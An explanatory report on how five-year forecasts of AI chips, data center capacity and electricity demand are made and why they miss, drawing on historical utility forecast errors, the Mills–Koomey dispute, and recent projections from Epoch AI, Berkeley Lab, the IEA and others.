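# Five-year forecasts of AI infrastructure and why they often fail

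## What does a five-year forecast of AI infrastructure predict?

AI infrastructure consists of the specialized chips used for artificial intelligence, the data centers that house them and the power supply that runs them. A five-year forecast estimates how much of this equipment will exist in five years, what it will cost, or how much electricity it will use. Utilities rely on such forecasts when deciding whether to build power plants, as do chipmakers when deciding whether to build factories.

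Five-year forecasts of AI infrastructure predict different quantities, such as the number of chips or the gigawatts of power that data centers will use. A power forecast may give either the most that data centers could draw or their average draw. Forecasts that look far apart can therefore agree, and it is hard to judge a forecast's accuracy without knowing which quantity it predicted.

### From the chip factory to the grid

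The chain begins with a design. Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the policy institute IAPS. Nearly all the designs then go to one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds the circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Huawei lost access to TSMC through US export controls and uses a separate chain. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC joins memory and processor in a step called packaging. All of these firms depend on other firms' machines, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most complex ones. Output grows only as fast as the slowest link, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research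 institute that tracks chips and data centers. In late 2025 the slowest link was perhaps memory.

Manufacturers mount the packaged chips in servers. A data center operator then connects thousands of servers, cools them, and powers them from the grid or on-site generators.

Forecasters attach a number to each link. For the chip industry, it is the number of chips sold or their combined compute, the computing capacity they provide for AI. For the buyers, it is spending. Quartz (2026) put the capital spending of the four largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which run very large fleets of data centers) at $413 billion in 2025 and a projected $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026. For a data center, it is usually IT power, the electric power its computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. Grid planners care more about the electricity data centers use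 over a year. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, projected that data centers would use about 6.7% to 12% of US electricity by 2028, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025) reports.

The last link in the chain is the training run, the single long computation that produces an AI model. Its size is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. By Epoch AI's estimate, the largest known run as of mid-2026 produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

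These numbers do not all change at the same time, since a chip that Nvidia has sold may wait months for a building with power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were in operation, assuming a chip takes one quarter to come online.

### Units and conversions

H100-equivalents measure a chip's computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts a chip by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. One Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s. Forecasts of chip numbers and forecasts of compute can therefore diverge within months. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the number of Google chips that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026,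 while their total compute doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

The unit is calculated from hardware specifications, so it can grow at a different rate from the work the hardware can do. Epoch AI found that in one year the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while compute, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold.

Power figures are also easy to misread because they can cover different equipment. An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, but Epoch AI puts the figure at 1,700 watts when the chip's share of the server, network and cooling is included. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 of these chips, so the chips alone could draw 11 megawatts (MW) and the whole installation 27 MW. IT power falls between those two figures because it includes the servers but not the cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates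 facility power, which covers everything on the site, by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for most others.

The most serious mistake is to confuse capacity, the most power a site can draw, with average load, the power it draws on average over a year. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that US data centers of all kinds drew a little over 20 gigawatts (GW) on average. The Virginia utility Dominion reported that its data centers used 60% of their capacity, and other experts said 40% to 50%. Dividing 20 GW by these shares gives a capacity of 33 to 50 GW, with a central figure of about 40 GW. A year has 8,760 hours, so an average load of 20 GW comes to about 175 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. An analyst who mistook the 40 GW for average load would get 350 TWh and start the forecast from a figure twice as high as it should be.

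Estimates of AI power use can differ largely because they measure different things, as two published figures for the end of 2025 show. Epoch AI estimated that running all the AI chips sold by then would take about 30 GW. *Gen AI power consumption surges higher faster* (Bizo, 2025), a note from the data center research firm Uptime Institute, projected 5 GW for generative AI. The 30 GW is facility power for every chip at full load, while the 5 GW is average IT load, which excludes cooling. Dividing 30 GW by 1.3 to remove cooling leaves 23 GW. If a fifth of the chips were not yet running and the rest drew 60% of their capacity, the average load would be about 11 GW. That is still about twice Bizo's figure, either because the estimates really disagree or because of which AI systems Bizo counted.

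The growth rate also depends on the unit. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record compute for a single data center has doubled every seven months and the record IT power every ten months. Over five years, those rates would multiply record compute by about 380 and record power by 64. The difference between them, a little over 40% a year, roughly matches the rate at which leading chips have become more energy-efficient.

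### Four things that people call forecasts

An extrapolated trend continues past growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year, and that the largest one in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, required about 300 MW. Five more doublings give 9.6 GW, and the paper projects about 9 GW for June 2030. The method is transparent, but it doesn't show whether anyone could build or pay for the result. The result also depends on where the trend line starts. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total AI compute had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That October, it estimated that quarterly sales had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The two quantities would grow at the same rate if growth were steady, but over five years the first rate implies a 390-fold increase and the second a 98-fold increase.

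A conditional scenario describes what would happen if something else happened first. In 2024, Epoch AI analyzed whether training runs could keep growing through 2030 and concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible if developers chose to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a claim about what is possible, so small training runs in 2030 would not refute it if developers had lost interest. Similarly, the epilogue to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* describes Europe aiming for 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031, up from 5%, if it adopts a far more ambitious policy. People often quote such numbers without the conditions attached to them.

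A probability estimate states how likely an outcome is, for instance an 80% chance that the largest data center at the end of 2031 will have between 3 and 15 GW of IT power (illustrative numbers). Such forecasts are the easiest to score and the least common. A range without a probability is not a probability estimate. Lawrence Berkeley's range of 6.7% to 12%, as reported by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, has no probability attached, so a reader cannot tell how surprising an outcome of 13% would be.

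Companies also announce plans. Quartz reported in 2026 that OpenAI's Stargate program had reached about 7 GW of planned capacity, toward a target of 10 GW. A plan describes what a company intends to build, and the company may also announce it to attract investors or secure a place in line for grid power. Epoch AI lists a planned project only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion.

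Different kinds of forecast can give different values for the same quantity. The largest site on Epoch AI's filtered list is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power due in the second quarter of 2028. If the power of the largest site instead kept doubling every ten months from its October 2026 level, it would be near 4 GW by then. Either growth in single sites is about to slow, or some company will start and finish a larger site in the next year and a half. The second is possible, since Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

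### Why five years

Five years is roughly how long the slowest parts of AI infrastructure take to build. In its supply estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chipmakers process a chip's logic about 12 weeks before the sale, and its memory and packaging about 8 weeks before. Data centers take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The most recent US power stations of more than 3 GW took around five years to build, and Epoch AI estimated that a rapid expansion of gas or solar power would take three to five years.

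A utility that wants a large new plant running at the end of 2031 has to decide about now, although the customers it is building for will not order most of their chips until 2030 or 2031. The utility therefore can't rely on a shorter forecast, as forecasters often do when they have the choice. Bizo, for example, limits the Uptime Institute's projection to about a year ahead because scenarios built on different assumptions diverge too much after that.

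### The build-out in late 2026

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the total compute of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when the first wave of demand after ChatGPT coincided with the release of the new H100. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

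If the total of 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 grew 2.6-fold in a year, it would reach about 52 million at the end of 2026. Power use would grow more slowly, because newer chips do more work per watt. If efficiency improved by 40%, the power required would rise from 30 GW to about 56 GW over the same year. This is consistent with past growth: *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) found that the power requirements of data centers have roughly doubled every year. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI.

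In November 2026, the largest single site by IT power was New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, with about 1,037 MW. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 824 MW. Colossus 2 had the most compute, however. The order by power is uncertain because New Carlisle's figure is only 1.1 times that of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI expects its estimate for a site to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

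US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. In June, Epoch AI also found that the capital spending of five hyperscalers was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

### How to measure a miss

The simplest measure of failure is the ratio of forecast to outcome. A ratio of 2 means the forecast was twice the outcome, and 0.5 means it was half. These misses are equally bad, but in percentage terms the first is off by 100% and the second by only 50%. A low forecast of a positive quantity can never be off by more than 100%, so averaging percentage errors makes high forecasts look worse than equally bad low ones. The Uptime Institute's projection of nearly 2 GW for AI systems, compared with Bizo's later estimate that they drew 2.5 GW in early 2025, gives a ratio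 of about 0.8.

The ratio of forecast to outcome is, on its own, a poor measure of how wrong the forecaster was about growth. A better measure is the difference between the predicted and actual growth factors, the numbers by which a quantity is multiplied each year. Suppose a utility expects demand to double in five years, but it quadruples. The ratio is 0.5, and the utility expected growth of 15% a year when the actual rate was 32%, so it missed more than half of the growth. A five-year forecast of AI compute could also come in at half the outcome when compute grows 2.5-fold a year. That forecaster would have assumed a growth factor of about 2.2, which is fairly close. But suppliers would still need to provide twice as much compute as forecast, so both measures are needed.

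The last test is whether the outcome fell inside the stated range, but that result means little without knowing how wide the range was. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that one developer could gather 2 to 45 GW of power by 2030 for a training run spread over several sites. The top of that range is more than 20 times the bottom, so an outcome inside it would show little forecasting skill, and an electricity planner could do little with the estimate. A single outcome outside an 80% range does not prove much either, because one in five should land there. Checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, requires many forecasts.

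All three measures require a known outcome, but outcomes in AI infrastructure are only partly known. Chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales, and in most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for those sales, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. A forecast of chip sales that differs from the central estimate by 20% may therefore have been exactly right.

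## How accurate were earlier forecasts of electricity demand?

Utilities have forecast electricity demand for decades, and most of the forecasts that researchers later checked were too high. Many forecasts of computers' electricity use were also too high until around 2020, when US data centers began to grow much faster than their recent history suggested.

### Utility forecasts since the 1970s

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, began publishing yearly projections of electricity demand in 1974. The projections were too high, and every year NERC cut the growth rate it expected. On a chart, the successive projections spread out above the line of actual demand like the ribs of a fan, so analysts call the episode the NERC fan.

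The repeated cuts are a worse sign than the overshoot. Any forecaster can miss a sudden slowdown, but one who then takes full account of it should be about as likely to raise the next forecast as to cut it. Ten yearly forecasts allow nine revisions, and if raises and cuts were equally likely, all nine would be cuts about one time in 500. Bad news can come in clusters, so this is only a rough guide, but such a run suggests that the forecasters cut too little each time.

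*The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) compared the NERC projections with benchmark forecasts from simple models that used well-established techniques. Such a comparison can help show whether the forecasters could have done better with what they knew. To be fair, it should be a hindcast, in which the simple model predicts what followed using only data available at the time. If the model overshoots as badly as the experts did, the slowdown was hard to foresee, but if it does better, the experts gave too little weight to evidence they had. The paper described its answers as partial. It also discussed decision analysis, in which a planner compares how each choice would turn out under several levels of demand.

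National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a review of the projections from 1974 to 1983, pointed to slower economic growth than utilities expected and to electricity prices that rose and stayed high as causes of the forecast errors. Either the utilities expected the price rise to be temporary, or they underestimated how much customers would cut back in response. The first mistake would be a wrong input to the forecasting model, while the second would be a flaw in the model itself, which even a perfect price forecast would not have fixed.

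The same kind of error led a public agency in the Pacific Northwest to default on its bonds. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, demand there had grown 7% a year for 20 years, and forecasters in the late 1960s and early 1970s assumed that it would keep growing at that rate, doubling about every ten years. To avoid the shortage this implied for the 1980s, the agency, the Washington Public Power Supply System, began building five nuclear plants, partly funded by municipal bonds. The energy shocks of the mid-1970s ended this trend, and the agency finished only one plant. In July 1983 it announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion of its bonds, at the time the largest municipal default in US history, and the bonds lost nearly 90% of their value. Some customers in the region still pay for the unfinished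 reactors in their monthly bills.

The 7% assumption was reasonable because it rested on 20 years of steady growth, which is more evidence than most forecasters get. The agency's main difficulty was that it had to commit to plants years before it could know whether the trend would hold. If growth had dropped to 3% (an illustrative figure), demand after ten years would have been about a third below the forecast.

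More recent utility forecasts erred in the same direction. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) compared the plans that twelve western US utilities filed in the early and mid-2000s with actual demand up to 2014. All but one had overestimated the growth of energy use. Eight of the eleven utilities that forecast peak demand had overestimated that too. Actual growth was slowest for the utilities that had forecast the fastest growth.

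The main cause was again the economy. According to the journal version of the study, *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning* (2018), the utilities assumed too much economic growth. The recession of 2008 and 2009 explains the first miss but not the ones that followed. The utilities lowered their later forecasts, but most expected the usual quick recovery and so overestimated demand again, the same pattern as in the NERC fan but on a smaller scale.

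Utilities with more complex models had only somewhat smaller errors. Those with a large share of industrial customers had bigger errors, probably because a single factory can change total demand by opening or closing. Data centers also add demand in large amounts, so they could be similarly hard to forecast. Carvallo and colleagues also found that the utilities built roughly as much capacity as they had planned, even though demand was lower than forecast. Some of that capacity replaced about 2.5 GW of retired plants. The researchers concluded that forecast accuracy may affect what utilities build less than people believe.

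Georgia Power's record is more mixed. In *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast*, Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues plotted the utility's forecasts of peak demand against the actual peaks. The forecasts made between 2007 and 2016 were consistently too high. From 2017 through the pandemic they were much closer, and in 2023 the forecast turned sharply upward again. The researchers suspect a financial motive, since utilities in the region recover the cost of new plants from customers and earn money on what they build. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the utility had the same motive when its forecasts were close.

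Forecasts that were too low are harder to find in this record, partly because the blackouts they contribute to may also have other causes, while a forecast that was too high can leave an abandoned reactor with a known cost. In August 2020, a heat wave pushed California's demand above its planning targets, and grid operators ordered cuts that left nearly half a million people without power. Because the heat and supply problems caused that shortfall, it isn't evidence that long-range forecasts run low, but it does show why a utility may prefer to err on the high side.

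### Half the grid for the digital economy

In May 1999 Mark Mills, an energy consultant, published a report for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal-industry association. Mills and Peter Huber summarized it in *Forbes* under the title "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming." Mills estimated that the Internet used about 8% of US electricity and the whole digital economy 13%. The forecast was that the digital economy would use half within a decade.

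Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, checked the 8% estimate one type of equipment at a time. They worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), and for some of the equipment they had measurements. These were their largest corrections, in TWh a year:

| Equipment | Mills | Koomey and colleagues | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
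| Mainframes at large Internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | Mills assumed 250 kilowatts each, including cooling; the memo puts it at 19 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Mills counted websites as servers, although one server can host dozens of sites |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Most exchanges are much smaller than Mills assumed |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | Mills assumed at least 1,000 watts for a PC and its accessories; the memo allows 200 for most |
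| Home PCs | 31 | 5 | The same, and fewer hours of use |

The corrections reduced the total from 295 TWh to about an eighth of that, or roughly 1% of US electricity. None of them required special foresight. For example, Mills had assumed that an ordinary mainframe drew about as much power as Berkeley Lab's new supercomputer, one of the most powerful in the world.

Mills defended the estimate before a House subcommittee in February 2000. He argued that companies and households had installed more than $1 trillion of information technology in three years, all of which plugs into a wall. Koomey (2000) replied in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* that spending is a poor guide to electricity use. Spending on mainframes had risen over ten years, while the power use of each machine had fallen by more than half. Mills also argued that official statistics counted much of the new equipment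 in a category called "other," but nearly two-thirds of that category was an accounting adjustment unrelated to computers. Koomey calculated that making and running all office, telephone and network equipment took about 3% of US electricity.

The memo did not address the growth forecast. Going from 13% to 50% in ten years means multiplying the share by about 3.8. Applying the same multiple to Koomey's 3% gives less than 12%. So even if Mills had been exactly right about growth, the bad starting point would have made the forecast more than four times too high.

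Mills's forecast was also wrong about growth. In 2010 data centers used about 2% of US electricity. Mills had forecast half, but his figure also included PCs, telephone equipment and chip factories. To reach half, these would have had to use 24 times as much electricity as the data centers, and nothing in the national statistics suggested that they did.

In the talk *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, Koomey (2026) listed other similarly inaccurate numbers from those years. One was the popular claim that Internet traffic doubled every 100 days, which would be more than a twelvefold increase in a year. Traffic actually doubled about every year.

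### Why computing grew faster than its electricity use

Koomey's explanation for such mistakes starts with an identity:

electricity use = computing demand × energy per unit of computing

Electricity use depends on the demand for computing multiplied by the energy needed for each unit of it. If demand triples and the energy per unit falls by two-thirds, electricity use does not change. A forecaster therefore has to predict two quantities that both change quickly, and a modest error in either can produce a large error in the result.

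The standard example is the period from 2010 to 2018. *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) found that the number of computing tasks running in the world's data centers, measured in virtual machines and similar units, rose by 550%, to 6.5 times its 2010 level. Electricity use rose by only 6%, from about 194 to 205 TWh. Energy use per task must therefore have fallen to 16% of its 2010 level (1.06 ÷ 6.5), a decline of about 20% a year. Without that improvement, data centers would have used more than 1,200 TWh in 2018.

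If a forecaster in 2010 had predicted the growth of computing perfectly but assumed that energy per unit of computing would fall by 10% a year, the assumption would have looked cautious. The actual fall was 20% a year, so the forecast for 2018 would have been about 540 TWh, or 2.6 times the outcome.

Energy per unit fell quickly because of better chips and two changes in how companies ran their computers. Tasoff (2021) explains in *Internet Energy Analysis Pitfalls* that earlier forecasters had failed to foresee these changes. One was virtualization, which lets a single physical server do the work of several that would otherwise sit mostly idle. The other was the move from companies' own server rooms to large cloud data centers. This move also misled anyone who looked only at the cloud companies, because their electricity use grew rapidly while that of traditional data centers shrank, and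 the total barely changed. Masanet and Koomey concluded that projections of computing's energy use are not accurate beyond a few years.

The best-known forecast from this period is *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, published in 2015 by Andrae and Edler, two Huawei researchers. They calculated three scenarios, in which data centers, networks and devices together could use 8%, 21% or 51% of the world's electricity by 2030. Much of the difference came from efficiency, and the share would reach 51% if efficiency did not improve enough. News stories tended to cite the larger numbers.

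The target year, 2030, is still four years away, but recent data allow a partial check. All computing used about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to Koomey (2026), in *New report out today*, so the 51% scenario is clearly out of reach and the 21% scenario very nearly so. For data centers alone, Andrae and Edler's three figures for 2030 were roughly 1,100, 3,000 and 8,000 TWh. Data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Their use would have to grow 44% a year from 2025 to reach 3,000 TWh, and about 18% a year to reach 1,100 TWh. The IEA found that data centers' electricity use grew 17% in 2025.

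The lowest of the three scenarios now looks quite good. In 2018 it would have looked too high, like the other two, because electricity use had hardly grown in eight years. The middle and upper scenarios were bad forecasts, but people who dismissed all three also turned out to be wrong.

### The reversal after 2020

Berkeley Lab had a good reputation on this subject after correcting Mills, and planners widely used its numbers. In 2016 it estimated that US data centers had used 70 TWh in 2014 and projected 73 TWh for 2020. *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports*, an online comparison of the lab's reports, calls this the lab's famous prediction of flat demand.

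That prediction was close for one made six years ahead. By Koomey's figures, data centers used about 2% of US electricity in 2020, which is roughly 80 TWh. The forecast was about 90% of that.

The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), Berkeley Lab's next full study after its 2016 report, estimated that data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity. That figure excludes cryptocurrency mining (Congressional Research Service, *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, 2026). Data centers' electricity use had more than doubled in three years, growing about 30% a year. The 2016 report made no projection for 2023, so it would be unfair to call this a forecasting error. But anyone who had extended its flat line to 2023 would have expected less than half the actual electricity use.

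Companies can move their servers to the cloud only once, and after most had done so, there was less efficiency left to gain. Then AI added a new kind of demand, which runs on power-hungry chips. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has lately fallen at least tenfold every year. Yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centers rose by 50% in 2025, when a forecast based only on that improvement would have predicted a collapse. Use rose because many more people used AI and because newer applications, such as video generation and agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer.

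The 2024 report projected that US data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh of electricity in 2028. In a talk about the findings, titled *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith (2025) explained that forecasts of three or four years can draw on chip orders and buildings under construction, but longer ones are much more speculative.

Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimated in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity. This was at the low end of the range in the laboratory's 2024 report, mostly because market analysts had since reduced their figures for chips shipped in 2023 and 2024, and because Smith and colleagues revised their assumptions about how much power AI servers draw when they answer users. Their new central estimate for 2028 was 464 TWh, close to the middle of the old range. The 2024 report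 has therefore held up so far, though its estimates lean slightly high.

### How the figures for 2030 have changed

Many forecasters have raised their figures since 2024, as E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* reports. But the published numbers cover different areas and different equipment, so the only safe comparison is between one organization's older and newer figures for the same thing. All of these cover data centers as a whole:

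| Forecaster | Area | Earlier projection for 2030 | 2026 projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World | 945 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh |
| Gartner | World | 980 TWh (2025) | Over 1,200 TWh |
| EPRI | United States | About 200 to 400 TWh (2024) | About 390 to 800 TWh |
| Berkeley Lab | United States | None | 649 TWh (range 521 to 843) |

The IEA's global projection has hardly changed. Its earlier figure of about 945 TWh is close to Japan's total electricity use, a comparison James (2026) also makes in *The electricity the world's data centres swallow may roughly double by 2030*. The IEA sees more demand than it did a year earlier, but also worse shortages of memory chips, grid connections and power equipment, which it thinks make the most aggressive scenarios for the next few years less likely.

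Gartner, a market research company, raised its forecast for 2030 by more than a fifth in about seven months. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) gives the new numbers: 447 TWh in 2025, 565 TWh in 2026 and over 1,200 TWh by 2030. Gartner's and the IEA's figures differ by 8% for 2025 but by more than 25% for 2030, because Gartner's imply growth of about 22% a year and the IEA's about 14%. Gartner also reports a "power demand" of 290 GW in 2030. This must be capacity, of which data centers would use a little under half on average, because an average demand of 290 GW would come to about 2,500 TWh over the year.

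EPRI, a research institute funded by the electricity industry, changed its forecast the most. The low end of its 2026 range is about the same as the high end of its 2024 range.

For Berkeley Lab's new estimate, Smith and colleagues started from shipments of servers and AI chips, worked out how many would still be running in 2030, multiplied by the average power each draws, and added cooling and other overhead. They then tested changes to their assumptions separately. Cutting AI chip shipments by 15% lowered the result from 649 to 578 TWh. Replacing AI chips after four years instead of five gave 590 TWh. The biggest change came from raising the 2030 utilization of the servers that answer users' requests from 20% to 30% and their idle power from 20% to 30% of the maximum, which gave 782 TWh. That increase of 133 TWh, in the United States alone, is about half the gap between the IEA's and Gartner's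 global projections. Few outsiders can observe how busy these servers are or how much power they draw when idle.

Market analysts also cut their projections of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half between editions. During 2025 they raised their projections of revenue. Both changes make sense if companies buy fewer but larger and more powerful chips, though a forecaster who tracked only the number of chips would have seen a slump.

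Smith and colleagues project 649 TWh for the United States in 2030. They put the IEA's 2025 projection for the same year at about 430 TWh, a third lower, although the two used broadly similar methods. They attribute the gap to different assumptions about chip shipments. They lack data on where companies install custom chips such as Google's, so they assume that all of them go to the United States, which probably raises their figure. The IEA's global projection of 950 TWh is another reason for caution. If the United States used 649 TWh of that, only about 300 TWh would remain for all other countries, less than the IEA's own figures leave for them. One of the two US projections is likely to be far off.

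Percentages are harder to interpret because they also depend on a forecast of all other electricity use. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh for data centers would be 11.8% of US electricity in 2030 if total demand grows as NERC, the organization behind the fan, now projects. That projection implies that demand outside data centers will grow by 24% in six years. From 2005 to 2023, total US electricity use grew only 0.3% a year. If demand outside data centers grew at that rate, the same 649 TWh would be about 14% of the total. A reader might mistake the higher percentage for a higher forecast of data center demand, even though only the forecast of other demand changed.

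People also often confuse AI with data centers in general. In Gartner's 2026 estimate, AI servers account for 31% of data center electricity, or about 175 of the 565 TWh. The IEA's category of AI-focused data centers is different again, because ordinary data centers can also contain AI servers. The confusion distorts growth rates most. Applying the 50% growth of AI-focused data centers in 2025 to all data centers for five years would give nearly 3,700 TWh in 2030, almost four times the IEA's projection.

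All of these revisions except the IEA's have been large increases. In the 1970s, NERC's forecasters repeatedly cut their forecasts, which were still too high. Today's repeated increases may likewise mean that forecasters are adjusting too slowly and that their forecasts are still too low. But two or three revisions are much weaker evidence than NERC's nine, and forecasters may have raised their figures together because they read the same news.

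### Are the current forecasts too high?

In the August 2026 talk, Koomey said that conventional forecasts of US electricity demand are likely to be at the high end of the plausible range. Use of AI may grow less than expected if AI companies raise prices to cover their costs, or if local opposition and equipment shortages slow construction. The energy used per unit of service may also fall faster than expected if smaller models and specialized chips handle more of the computing.

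Koomey also points to incentives. Utilities earn money by building, and they fear a blackout more than charging customers for an unused plant. Technology companies want power available wherever they might need it, so they approach several utilities about the same project. As a result, the interconnection queue, the list of projects that have asked for a grid connection, can count one data center many times. Levy (2025) reported that some utilities expect to need two or three times as much electricity within a few years, and that regulators wonder whether they can trust these forecasts.

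Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* estimated that the forecasts utilities file with the federal regulator overstate growth from data centers by about 40%, either in its size or in how soon it will arrive. RMI, an energy research organization, cites the firm's estimate as an excess of 25 GW by 2030.

Manickaraj and colleagues estimated how likely the utilities' growth forecasts were to come true. They began with 4.3 GW of data center capacity in the Southeast and ran 100,000 simulations, each using growth rates drawn at random from 15 published forecasts. The utilities' forecasts were higher than the vast majority of the results. Grist reports that Greenlink Analytics, the nonprofit where three of the four researchers work, puts the chance of the growth the utilities are planning for at about 0.2%.

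Growth at the rate implied by the utilities' figures may be unlikely for the Southeast, but odds of 500 to 1 against it are hard to believe. The simulations can only reflect the 15 forecasts they are based on, some of which are out of date. Most of those forecasts cover the whole country or the world, and demand in a region that attracts data centers can easily grow faster than either. The utilities' figures imply growth of about 25% a year from 2025 to 2030, which is close to the 22% or so that Berkeley Lab's central estimate from June 2026 implies for the country as a whole.

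Koomey also points out that total US electricity use rose by only 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. A similar comparison worked well against Mills, whose claims implied an acceleration that did not appear in the national totals. It works less well now because total use can grow slowly while data centers' use grows very fast. Even Berkeley Lab's steep central estimate adds an average of only 76 TWh a year between 2024 and 2030, less than 2% of US electricity use.

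Koomey also said in the talk that nobody has any idea how much electricity AI will use even a few years from now. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could know that current forecasts are too high rather than too low. Koomey presents the claim that they are too high as a personal judgment, and it may be a good one. Nvidia paid for an earlier version of this work, according to the acknowledgements in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025). It is not obvious which way that would push the conclusions, because a chip company wants utilities to build power plants but also wants the public not to worry about them.

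The opposing argument is that the old overestimates now mislead people. Analysts learned from them that forecasts of computing's electricity use tend to be too high, which was a sound lesson while companies had idle servers to consolidate. Anyone who applied it in 2020 would have missed a doubling in that use within three years. Mills's forecast is a particularly poor guide because its worst error was about how much electricity computers used at the time, and current estimates for data centers are nowhere near eight times too high. Berkeley Lab's figure for 2024 fell within its range, at the low end, and the IEA's projection for 2025 was about right.

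Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different forecasts. The evidence of inflation is about utilities' forecasts, which rely partly on requests from developers who may never build. Forecasts based on chip shipments can be wrong for other reasons, for example about where the chips go and how heavily they are used, but they avoid duplicate requests because a company buys each chip only once. A planner who cut Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh to correct for the excess in utilities' forecasts would be correcting for duplicate requests that the figure never included.

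## How much announced data center capacity gets built on time?

Developers announce far more data center capacity than they build, and much of what they build opens late. In the past, about 72% of US data centers scheduled to open within four quarters opened on time, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). The bank expected about 60% of the capacity due within one year to open on time, and 50% of the capacity due within two years. Total capacity can still come close to forecasts, because some of the data centers that open were not on any list of planned projects.

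### From land to first power

A developer starts by buying, leasing or reserving land. The local government may have to rezone it, which gives opponents a chance to object. In Wake County, North Carolina, Natelli Investments withdrew its plans for a 250 MW data center after zoning changes and protests, as Rogelberg reported in *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026).

The developer then asks a utility for power, and the utility studies whether its grid can supply it. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a region with plenty of electricity may still have little room where the data center would connect, because nearby lines and transformers have their own limits. The wait for a grid connection is seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and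 Ontiveros, 2026), an article from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centers. Developers can avoid the wait by generating power on site, but then they need a gas supply and a permit for the emissions.

Hyperscalers can pay for construction out of their earnings, while smaller companies usually have to borrow. In autumn 2026 some bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, yielded more than 16%, as Wheatley reported in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (2026). CoreWeave also gets some of the money from its customers, and expected about $9 billion in advance payments and deposits within three months, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026).

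Developers also need cash to reserve equipment. Several large makers of power equipment are sold out of their main products for the next three to four years, and buyers of on-site power systems commonly pay 10% to 15% up front to hold a place in line. A developer can announce a project without having the money to equip it.

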